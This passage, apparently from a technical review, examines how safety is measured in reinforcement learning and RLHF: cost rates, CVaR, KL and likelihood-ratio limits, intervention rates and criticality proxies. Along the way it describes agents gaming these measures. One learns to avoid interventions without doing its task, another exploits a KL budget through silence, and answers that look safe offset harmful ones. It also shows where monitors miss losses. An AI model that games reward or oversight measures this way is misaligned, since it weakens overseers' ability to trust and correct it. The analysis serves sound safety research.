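The excess is 100 × 225 = 22,500 in Run B and 5 × 975 = 4,875 in Run C. The worst 10% of episodes in Run C are the five terrible ones and 95 ordinary ones, which average (5,000 + 475) / 100 = 54.75. The worst 1% are the same five and five ordinary ones, which average 502.5.

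All three runs meet the limit on average. Run C is the safest by cost rate, second safest by excess and by its worst 10%, and the most dangerous by its worst 1%. Choosing between the runs requires knowing what the costs stand for. Run C did the least damage if an unsafe step means a scuffed floor, but it is the most dangerous if 1,000 unsafe steps in a row mean a robot pinning someone against a wall.

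The average of the worst 1% is also noisy because it depends on ten episodes. If the true frequency of terrible episodes in Run C is five in 1,000, a repeat run would have two or fewer about 12% of the time. The worst 1% would then average 204 or less, and Run C would look safer than Run B by this measure too.

Eckel et al. and Günster et al. both write CVaR as the average of all cases at or above the cost where the tail starts. This matches the formula above when no two costs are equal, but ties can change the result. In Run C, the worst 1% starts at a cost of 5, which 995 episodes share, so this version averages all 1,000 episodes and gives about 10 instead of 502.5.

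### All the cost, or only the excess

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate as the measure of safety during training, a choice they call "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Their main reason is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. A lower excess does not always mean this, since Run A has 25,000 unsafe steps and an excess of zero. The cost rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, and multiplying it by the length of an episode gives the average cost per episode, which is easy to check against the limit.

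They also argue that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, so a measure should include all of them. This is the weakest part of the argument. It holds if each unsafe step does the same harm regardless of the steps around it, but a motor that runs too hot for 250 seconds in a row may burn out, while one that does so for ten separate periods of 25 seconds may not.

Whether the excess is a sensible measure depends on what the limit means. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023) that a limit on the whole episode suits quantities such as total energy consumption, whereas avoiding accidents requires a limit at every step. An agent that stays within an energy budget has done nothing wrong. But if each unit of cost is a catastrophe, the limit should be zero, not 25. The excess is then the total cost, so the two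 measures rank runs of equal length in the same way.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings up and down can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable. Runs A and B are an example. They also note that early harm can be averaged away over a very long run. An agent that takes 10,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.01 after 1 million steps and 0.001 after 10 million, though the harm is the same.

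The excess doesn't always reflect swings in cost either. The formal limit applies to a policy's average cost, so an engineer may compare the average of each batch of episodes with the limit. Suppose she uses batches of ten in Run B. If the bad episodes are spread evenly, each batch contains one and averages 25, so the excess is zero. If the 100 bad episodes happen one after another, ten batches each average 250 and the total excess is again 22,500.

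### The results in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on 18 tasks, with three runs per task. Runs lasted 10 million steps for the two simpler robots and 100 million for the four-legged Doggo. PPO received no information about cost, PPO-Lagrangian adjusted a penalty as described above, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) recalculated its penalty from scratch at each update. The table gives each score as a fraction of PPO's score, averaged over the tasks. "Violation" is the amount by which the finished agent's average cost exceeded 25.

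| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit and had about a quarter of PPO's cost rate, but earned only about a quarter of the reward. CPO earned most of PPO's reward but also had much of its cost rate. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because CPO is meant to enforce the limit throughout training and had done better than Lagrangian methods in earlier research. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also caution that they tuned the algorithms by hand and that the results may not show any of them at its best.

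The 0.245 is a ratio to PPO's cost rate, so it doesn't show whether training stayed within the limit of 0.025. If PPO's cost rate on a task were 0.06, a quarter of it would be about 0.015, which is below the limit. If PPO's rate were 0.2, a quarter would be about 0.05, or twice the limit.

An agent may also have a low cost because it never learned to do anything. On the six Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 22% of PPO's cost rate and a reward of 0.0. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk, but the constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely. One of Xu and colleagues' walking robots looked safe for a similar reason.

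### How long each violation lasts

Eckel and colleagues think the cost rate paints too simple a picture, because it treats one long violation like many short ones. Their measure is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. For each batch of episodes, they calculate

MCC = the largest value, over the episodes in the batch, of (longest unbroken run of unsafe steps) / (steps in the episode).

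The *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC, is the average of MCC over many batches. A value of 0.2 means that, on average, the worst episode in a batch had an unbroken violation lasting a fifth of its length. Because agents change as they learn, Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training. They also calculate CVaR by averaging only the batches with the highest values, such as the top 10%.

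The experiment compared five algorithms on a simple task in which an agent earns reward for approaching the centre of a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside it. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. In the hardest version, the circle has several notches where an agent can settle without finding the best route. The results below are averages over three runs. WCSAC limits CVaR instead of the average cost, and TRPO-Lagrangian is similar to PPO-Lagrangian.

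| Measure | CPO | WCSAC | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate in training | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| EMCC, first third | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Cost per episode of the finished agent | 8.28 | 0.01 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but late in training the longest violations lasted about 10 steps with CPO and 25 with WCSAC. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. The comparison is slightly unfair to CPO, because its batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the maximum of ten episodes tends to be higher. This strengthens their conclusion about training. After training, however, WCSAC's agents were safer, since they incurred almost no cost while CPO's exceeded the limit.

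TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC late in training, but its agent drove straight through the circle in every episode, spending only about nine steps inside each time. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost. A low, steady EMCC alongside a constant cost above the limit suggests that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on unsafe behaviour.

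Across the tasks tested, EMCC tended to fall during training for algorithms that learn only from their latest experience, such as CPO. For algorithms that reuse stored experience, it showed no clear trend and sometimes rose towards the end. Early training is therefore not always the most dangerous part.

EMCC suits harms that grow with time, such as speeding or staying in a forbidden zone, but it measures sudden harms poorly. If a robot hits a person in a single step of a 1,000-step episode, the episode scores 0.001, the lowest possible value above zero. In the example of the three runs, Run C's terrible episodes score 1.0 because every step was unsafe. A bad episode in Run B could score anything from 0.001 to 0.25, depending on whether its 250 unsafe steps were scattered or consecutive, which can't be determined from the total cost.

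### Why a limit on the average permits catastrophes

If costs are never negative and the average is at most d, the share of episodes that cost M or more is at most d / M. With a limit of 25, up to one episode in 40 could cost 1,000 or more. To guarantee at most one such episode in a million, the engineer would have to lower the limit to 0.001. By the rule of three, she would then need about three million clean episodes to show that the agent meets it.

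Costs of 0 and 1 make this worse. A collision that lasts one step has a cost of 1, so an agent that hit a pedestrian once in every episode would average 1, well under a limit of 25. The engineer could raise the cost of a collision to 1,000, but she would then have to decide how heavily to weigh a catastrophe, which is much the same guess that the constraint was supposed to spare her.

Günster and colleagues point out that limiting expected cost can fail to ensure safety when most outcomes are mild and a few are extreme, so they limit CVaR instead. In Run C, the worst 1% of episodes have an average cost of 502.5, so a limit of 25 on this average would reject the run. A chance constraint that allowed 1% of episodes to cost more than 25 would accept it, whether the five bad episodes cost 26 each or 1,000 each.

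CVaR works only if the chosen share is small enough. Eckel and colleagues ran WCSAC with a share of 0.5, following the original research on that algorithm. The worst half of Run C averages (5,000 + 2,475) / 500 = 14.95, which is within the limit because, much as in the overall average, the five catastrophes are averaged with many ordinary episodes, in this case 495.

### When a limit of zero works

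When costs can't be negative, an average cost of zero means that practically every episode has zero cost. A limit of zero therefore forbids catastrophes, but it is hard to get an agent to learn under that limit.

Zhang and colleagues report that when the limit on an episode's cost is close to zero, the agent often either fails to improve or still has a cost above zero. Small risks compound over thousands of steps, and the total cost doesn't show which action was bad. A Lagrangian method also lowers its penalty only when the cost is below the limit, so if the limit is zero, the penalty can never fall because the cost can't be negative.

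A limit of zero at every step is too late for some dangers, such as a car that is already going too fast to stop. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the expected future cost after each action,

E[c_t + γc_{t+1} + γ²c_{t+2} + …] ≤ δ,

where γ is the discount factor, here applied to costs. They use δ = 0.1. If γ is 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the sum, so the limit rules it out while there is still time to change course. But a 10% chance of a violation on the very next step adds only 0.1, which the limit allows.

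To keep to this limit, their method has a neural network propose an action, then makes up to 20 small corrections, each of which reduces the predicted future cost, until the prediction falls below δ. They aim for a finished agent that causes no cost, but accept violations during training. They say that preventing those as well relies on a known model of how the system moves or a carefully designed safety function.

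Günster and colleagues explain that δ can't be zero in practice because their network's estimate of average future cost is always slightly above zero, even in safe states, so a limit of zero would reject everything. It would also prevent the exploration the network needs to improve. They therefore let the program adjust δ after each episode, lowering it when the actual cost exceeds a small budget and raising it when the cost is under budget. They also store unsafe experiences separately to reduce forgetting, much as Xu and colleagues did.

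A limit of zero catastrophes is easiest to meet when the learner has help enforcing it. Blocking met this limit in Pong, where a safe move was always available and the overseer recognised when to use it. Without those conditions, the agent may not meet the limit, and the engineer still has to measure how far it is from zero.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

For language models, researchers have mostly set a limit on average harm rather than a limit of zero, which might seem easy to meet because a model can always decline to answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward that a second model has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023), people judge helpfulness and harm separately. The helpfulness judgments train a reward model, and the harm judgments train a cost model that scores each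 answer. The language model learns to maximise reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit.

These costs can be negative. An answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less, and a very safe answer may score −10. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, where one answer costs −10 and the other 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although the second answer is harmful. The paper calls this *safety compensation*. If all safe answers scored −10 and all harmful ones 5, two-thirds of the answers could be harmful and the average would still be zero. In Safety Gym, a perfectly safe episode can offset only 25 units of cost elsewhere, but there is no such limit on how much a safe answer can offset here.

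The training signal encourages the same trade. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity that Safe RLHF maximises as the average of

r − λ(c − d),

where r is the reward, c the cost and d the limit. Changing a harmless answer's cost from −5 to −15 earns 10λ. Changing a harmful answer's cost from 5 to −5 earns exactly the same, although only the second change prevents any harm.

Peng and colleagues replace an answer's cost c with max(c, 0), so an answer gets no credit for being safer than necessary. The average of max(c, 0) is zero only if every answer is safe. In one test, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't reduce the number of unsafe answers, but training with their method, RePO, did. They also compared the methods on two other models, Alpaca-7B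 and Llama3.2-3B.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

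After Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was well below the limit of zero, but almost a quarter of its answers were still unsafe. With Alpaca, Safe RLHF and RePO differ little in average cost, yet Safe RLHF left more than twice as many unsafe answers. The same cost model both trained and judged the language models, which may make all the results in the third column look better than they are. GPT-4 judged many more answers unsafe, but mostly on a different set of prompts, so the two columns aren't directly comparable, though RePO did better than Safe RLHF in both.

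According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), many researchers limit expected cost because it is hard to keep the cost of every possible answer below zero with neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, and provides one that holds with high probability. This makes engineers surer about the average, but low-cost answers can still offset high-cost ones. A model that always gave the two answers costing −10 and 5 would pass with complete certainty.

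Two papers from 2026 deal with the tail instead. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst share α of answers, so that excellent answers can't make up for terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of costs with that of the model before safety training. The method ranks each model's answers from least to most costly, compares answers of the same rank, and adds up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower. This total must reach a set amount. The engineer can weight the gaps, and putting all the weight on the worst answers makes this a requirement on CVaR.

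In their experiments on a small language model, their own cost model classified 55% of answers as safe before safety training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR weighting. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers, so an engineer who compared only the averages would have chosen Safe RLHF.

The improvement is less certain on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. Both figures varied by about seven percentage points between the three training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

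The method can also allow some offsetting. It adds up only the gaps where the new model does better, so a model could reach the required total with large gains on ordinary answers while its worst answers became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average or the CVaR improves by the full amount only if the new model does no worse at any point the weighting covers. They say any such worsening typically shrinks towards zero during training, but the requirement doesn't rule it out.

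## What do deviation-based measures show, and do they agree with the others?

Chittepu and colleagues judged a language model partly by comparing it with an earlier version of itself. Deviation-based measures all need a reference like this, and they record how far an agent's behaviour or results differ from it. Most agents differ from their reference often, so engineers get plenty of data without waiting for a catastrophe. However, the size of a difference doesn't reliably indicate how harmful it is, and even a small one may be fatal.

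### Four references

When a program learns to drive under human supervision, an engineer can compare its actions with the overseer's by counting the steps on which they differ or, for actions such as steering angles, measuring the size of the difference. Since the overseer can't state her choice at every step, some systems predict when the two would differ. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho developed for simulated driving, uses a second model to predict whether the program's action would differ from a reference driver's by more than a set amount. If so, the reference driver takes over. Successors such as EnsembleDAgger also hand over control when several copies of the program disagree.

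Another possible reference is a *trusted policy*, such as the behaviour of careful drivers in general. Drivers vary, so a trusted policy gives each action a probability instead of naming one correct action. The *likelihood ratio* of an action is the agent's probability of taking it divided by the trusted policy's. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, averages the logarithm of this ratio over the agent's behaviour:

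KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a)),

where π(a) is the agent's probability of action a, τ(a) is the trusted policy's, and the sum runs over all actions. The unit is the *nat*. If trusted drivers brake half the time at a certain junction and swerve half the time, an agent that always brakes has a likelihood ratio of 2 for braking and a KL of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the agent sometimes does something that the trusted policy never does, the KL is infinite.

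The other two references are levels of *return*, the total reward from an episode. *Conservative exploration* requires that, at every point in training, the agent has collected at least a set share, such as 90%, of the reward that an existing policy would have earned by then. *Variance* is the mean squared difference between each return and the agent's own average return, and researchers use it on the theory that erratic agents are dangerous.

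### Stepping in when the deviation is too large

Many systems intervene when a deviation crosses a threshold. SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), uses a *backup policy* that is safe from the starting position but may be bad at the task. For each action the agent proposes, SAILR estimates the chance of disaster if the agent takes that action and the backup policy controls everything afterwards. It then subtracts the chance of disaster if the backup policy chose the current action too. The difference is the action's *advantage*, which here means extra danger. If the advantage exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

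Suppose the backup policy has a 1% chance of crashing on a certain road, and overtaking raises this to 4%. The advantage is three percentage points, so a threshold of two points blocks the move. On black ice, the backup policy might have a 60% chance of crashing and the agent's action a 55% chance. The advantage is negative, so the rule allows the action. A rule that blocked every action with a high total risk would instead hand control to the backup policy, which is more likely to crash here.

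If the estimates are correct, the chance of disaster under this rule is at most

(the backup policy's chance) + η / (1 − γ),

where γ is again the discount factor. With η at zero, the agent is at least as safe as the backup policy. With η at 0.001 and γ at 0.99, the extra risk could reach 10 percentage points, because small permitted deviations add up. The agent also learns from each intervention. SAILR treats it as the end of the episode, with a penalty of −1, so the finished agent tends to avoid actions that would trigger the rule. Wagener and colleagues prove that a well-trained agent is then almost as safe as the backup policy even without the rule. The cost is lost reward if the best way of doing the task passes through situations that the rule forbids.

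Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019), in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, show how the permitted risk has to shrink as a task gets longer. They allow an agent to take any action whose future danger would be at most x if a baseline policy took over afterwards. But the agent keeps choosing its own actions, so its real danger can be higher. Their limit on the total danger depends on how far the agent departs from the baseline at each later step, measured by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The limit is x if the agent never departs from the baseline, and Tx if it departs completely at each of T steps. To guarantee that the risk of an accident is at most 1% over 1,000 steps, x can therefore be at most one in 100,000, and over an endless task it must be zero.

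Sometimes no reference policy is available while the agent runs. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied a program that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. It performs better than a simple rule when network conditions resemble its training data, and typically worse when they don't. They tested three signals for switching to the simple rule: unfamiliar network conditions, disagreement among five copies of the program, and disagreement among five estimates of future reward. Because the signals have different units, the researchers set the thresholds to give equal performance under the training conditions, then compared the signals under other conditions. The choice of signal made a large difference. All three measure unfamiliarity or doubt rather than harm, and copies trained on the same data could agree on the same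 mistake.

An intervention rate can measure either deviation or danger, depending on when the overseer steps in. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse two extremes. If the overseer stops every action that differs from the best policy, the rate measures how often the agent departs from that policy, and only the best policy brings it to zero. If the overseer stops only one specific bad action, the rate measures how often the agent attempts a catastrophe, and many policies bring it to zero, including useless ones. In one simulated task, the overseer stopped a spacecraft when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, while one that was also penalised for straying from an earlier policy, using a KL penalty, learned to land. An engineer who reports that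 interventions have stopped therefore needs to say what triggered them and whether the agent still does its job.

### How much harm a limit on deviation allows

Suppose the trusted policy causes a catastrophe in one episode in a million. An engineer limits how far the agent may deviate from that policy and wants to know how likely a catastrophe could become within that limit.

Suppose a cap on the likelihood ratio stops the agent from making any course of action more than 10 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If a catastrophe has a probability of 0.000001 under the trusted policy, its probability under the agent is at most 10 × 0.000001, or one in 100,000. This is the argument for *quantilizers*, a design that the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor studied in 2016. A quantilizer ranks everything the trusted policy might do by expected reward and samples from the best tenth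 by probability. Each option in that tenth becomes 10 times as likely as before, so even if the reward wrongly favours catastrophic plans, their total probability rises at most tenfold. The design limits performance, because it can't beat the best tenth of what the trusted policy already does.

The cap must apply to the whole episode. Suppose a catastrophe requires six particular actions in a row, and the trusted policy takes each with probability one in ten. The trusted policy then causes the catastrophe once in a million episodes. An agent allowed to be 10 times as likely as the trusted policy to take each action could cause it every time.

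A KL limit allows far more. Let p be the probability of catastrophe under the trusted policy and q the agent's. If the engineer sorts all courses of action into "catastrophe" and "everything else", the KL between the two simplified distributions can't exceed the original KL. With a budget of 1 nat, this means

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 1.

A KL limit of 1 nat allows an agent to raise the probability of a catastrophe from p = 0.000001 to q = 0.095, because the divergence is then 1.09 − 0.09 = 1.00. The agent can reach this limit by scaling down the probability of everything else in proportion. The catastrophe becomes 95,000 times as likely, but KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 11.5, and multiplies it by 9.5%.

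A limit of 0.01 on the total variation distance from the trusted policy lets the agent add up to one percentage point to the probability of any event, including actions that the trusted policy never takes.

| Limit on the agent's deviation over an episode | Highest chance of catastrophe if the trusted policy's is 1 in a million | If it is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
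| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| KL of 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| KL of 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

If the trusted policy's catastrophe rate falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the likelihood-ratio guarantee becomes a thousand times stronger, but the highest catastrophe rate a 1-nat KL limit allows falls only from 9.5% to 5.9%. To match a likelihood-ratio cap of 10 when the trusted policy's rate is one in a million, the KL limit would have to be about 0.000014 nats, which leaves almost no room to improve on the trusted policy.

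These are worst cases, which an agent reaches only if the catastrophic course of action earns more reward than the alternatives. An agent with a harmless reward may use its whole deviation budget without raising the risk. A limit on deviation matters most when the reward is wrong, and in that situation it makes sense to plan for the worst case.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Engineers rarely have the trusted policy itself, so they usually measure the agent's deviation from a program that learned to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that KL limits then become unreliable. This affects language models, because developers commonly start with a model that predicts human text and limit the KL divergence from that model during reinforcement learning.

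Part of the trouble is that an agent can be close to an imitation of a person, and the imitation close to the person, while the agent is far from the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.5%. The person's KL from the imitation is only −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

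Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result about an ideal imitator that considers every program that could describe the person and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program is "act like this person until event E happens, then pursue the highest reward". If E has never happened, no past data can rule this program out, so the imitator must give it some weight. An agent can wait for E and then behave as the program describes. Its total KL divergence from the imitator depends on the length of the program's extra instructions. If they take 100 bits, the divergence is at most about 69 nats, however long the agent pursues the highest reward.

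More training data barely helps, because it still leaves other events unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events keep occurring, and they compare this to self-driving car companies, which still encounter road conditions they have never seen after collecting enormous datasets. The proof concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, so they also ran an experiment.

The researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation with a student. A language model, Mixtral, played the student and also served as the imitation of a human teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and each conversation ended after 256 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The agent had a total KL budget for each conversation. With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early to say nothing, and the student soon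 said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and staying silent used almost no more KL. With 10 nats, the agent reached this silence only some of the time.

A second language model, GPT-3.5, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of paired comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. A KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its measured distance from the imitation suggested.

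Lengthening the conversations without raising the KL budget reduced the average KL per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the KL per token is low, so the total KL over an episode is more informative.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited silence, a simple behaviour that the imitation didn't rule out. The theory also predicts that the behaviour will be simple because it maximises reward, but that was not why silence was simple. Nor was the outcome catastrophic, since a silent teacher is only unhelpful.

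Limiting total variation distance works less well than limiting KL, even if the engineer has the trusted policy itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, and those are the ones to worry about if the reward is wrong. A KL limit at least rules out actions the reference policy never takes.

### A person who can be asked

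Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it isn't sure what the person would do. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model predicts that a driver brakes 70% of the time and swerves 30%, and another predicts 90% and 10%. The imitator then brakes 70% of the time, swerves 10% of the time, and asks the driver what to do the remaining 20% of the time.

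If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a KL limit against the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit against the person. An agent within the limit can't take an action that the person would never take. But if the person takes an action once in a million episodes, a 1-nat limit still allows the agent to take it in up to 9.5% of episodes.

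The chance that the agent asks a question falls towards zero over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large system. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, though they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible. The agent may also have to stop and wait for a person at any time.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study a similar arrangement but measure deviation in outcomes instead of actions. In their model, a learner can ask a mentor what to do. The learner's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. If the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner has a 97% chance, the regret is two percentage points. The learner can act differently from the mentor at every step and still have no regret, as long as its choices are equally safe.

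Plaut and colleagues also require total regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. This is stricter than most learning theory, which requires only that average regret per step approach zero. A learner that has 100 accidents in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million meets the usual standard because its accident rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, even though the number of accidents grows tenfold. Their method follows the mentor's earlier answers in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. In their 2025 paper on irreversible environments, they explain that the key is to set the method's parameters according to the length of the run. Total regret doesn't shrink during a run, since nothing can undo earlier risks.

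An engineer can't measure this regret because she never sees the probabilities it is calculated from, so she has to rely on the proof and its assumptions about the mentor. Regret also doesn't measure how safe the mentor is. If the mentor causes a catastrophe in one run out of five, a learner that does the same has no regret.

### How much a mistake would cost

*Criticality* measures the damage that a deviation would do if it happened now. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

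c(t, n) = (expected return under the agent's policy) − (expected return if it acts at random for n steps from time t).

In Pong, criticality is close to zero when the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to recover from a wrong move, and high when the ball is about to arrive. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a shorter paper also by Grushin, Woods and colleagues, explains that the test uses random actions instead of the ones the agent rates worst because those ratings may not reveal the agent's weaknesses.

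To estimate criticality accurately, a program has to run the game many times from the same moment, which is too slow for a live warning and usually requires a simulator. Grushin and colleagues therefore used a *proxy* that is faster to compute, the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action ratings. They reasoned that the choice of action matters most when the agent rates its options very differently. They tested the proxy on Pong and a shooting game called Beamrider, using agents trained with A3C and APE-X.

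Grushin and colleagues call the relationship between the proxy and true criticality "noisy, weak". In Pong, a higher proxy value didn't always mean higher criticality, and the A3C agent seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations. To compensate, the researchers converted each proxy value into a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can take before the chance of losing more than a chosen amount of reward exceeds 5%. In tests on new cases, the 95% bounds behind these margins held between 93% and 100% of the time. The margins are therefore fairly trustworthy, but they limit only how often a large loss happens, not its size. A poor proxy also makes the margins small, so safe moments may look dangerous.

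In Beamrider, the margins were smaller on average just before the agent's ship was destroyed. With a tolerated loss of one point, the A3C agent's average margin was 9.2 random actions overall and 2.5 one step before destruction. For the APE-X agent, the averages were 4.7 and 2.0. Just before destruction, the proxy was among its highest 5% of values in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X.

An overseer who watched only that 5% of moments would see far more danger than one who watched moments at random. But she would still miss 53% of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's. A warning one step ahead may also come too late. She would also have to judge 500,000 moments over 10 million frames, which would take about 111 hours at the speed of the Pong overseers.

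True criticality can be low at the moment of greatest danger. If the agent's own policy is about to destroy the ship, acting at random would do no worse, so the criticality is low. The proxy may still be high, because the agent has learned that its choice usually matters in such situations. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the definition.

### The objection to measuring safety by return

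Criticality is measured in reward, so it can miss any harm that the reward leaves out. Ray and colleagues make this objection to all safety measures based solely on return, including its variance, a minimum return and steady improvement in return, because they mix up task performance with safety. For example, a delivery robot that earns 100 points per parcel and loses nothing for hitting someone can have a steady return while it injures people.

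Variance also has the opposite fault. If one agent always earns 10 points and another earns 10 half the time and 20 the other half, the variances are 0 and 25, although the second agent never does worse than the first. A baseline level of return can also hide serious accidents, even with a penalty for them. Suppose the existing policy earns 100 points per episode and the agent must earn at least 90% as much in total. Over 1,000 episodes, it can fall 10,000 points short. If an accident means a return of −1,000, each one lowers the total by 1,100 points relative to the existing policy, so the agent can have nine accidents in 1,000 episodes, or 90 in 10,000, and still meet the requirement.

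One objection to Ray and colleagues is that someone still has to specify the harm when cost is separate from reward, and an error in the cost is just as dangerous. They respond that a program can learn a cost from people's judgments, just as it can learn a reward. They also conjecture that a cost will carry over more easily to new tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the two separate.

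Return is still the right measure when the harm is a loss of return. For example, a shop that lets an agent manage its stock may want assurance that profits won't fall more than 10% below what they would be under the current system, and this doesn't require anyone to label unsafe actions.

### Two agents compared

Deviation rates can rank two agents by safety in the wrong order. Suppose the overseer never causes a catastrophe. Agent D departs from her choice on 5% of steps, always harmlessly, such as by driving slightly further to the left. Agent E departs on only 0.01% of steps, but a tenth of those departures are catastrophic. Over 100,000 steps, D would depart about 5,000 times and cause no catastrophes, while E would depart about 10 times and cause about one.

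| Measure | Agent D | Agent E | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from the overseer's choice | about 5,000 | about 10 | E |
| Cost per 1,000 steps, if each departure costs 1 | 50 | 0.1 | E |
| Cost per 1,000 steps, if each catastrophe costs 1 | 0 | 0.01 on average | D, but both are far below Safety Gym's limit of 25 |
| Catastrophes | 0 | 1 on average, none in 37% of runs | D, or neither |

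The catastrophe rate is the departure rate multiplied by the share of departures that are catastrophic. For Agent D, this is 5% × 0, or zero. For Agent E, it is 0.01% × 10%, or one catastrophe per 100,000 steps. The departure rate alone doesn't include the share that are catastrophic, so it ranks agents reliably only if their departures are about equally dangerous.

The departure counts are also much more precise than the catastrophe counts. If departures are independent, Agent D's count would typically vary by about 1.4% from run to run and Agent E's by about 32%, far too little to explain a 500-fold difference. An engineer who trusted the departure counts would therefore be confident in the wrong answer. The catastrophe count points to the right answer but is very weak evidence. Even if Agent E has one catastrophe and Agent D none, chance could easily explain the difference. The engineer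 would need about 600,000 steps from each agent to expect six catastrophes against none, which would be significant at the usual 5% level.

Reviewing the departures combines the two kinds of evidence. The overseer can check Agent E's ten departures in a few seconds and skip the other 99,990 steps, but there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is catastrophic. Agent D's 5,000 departures would take a little over an hour at 0.8 seconds each. If all are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 5,000 on the share of departures that are catastrophic, and therefore 3 in 100,000 on the rate per step. That limit is three times Agent E's true rate, so even a complete review could not show that Agent D is safer.

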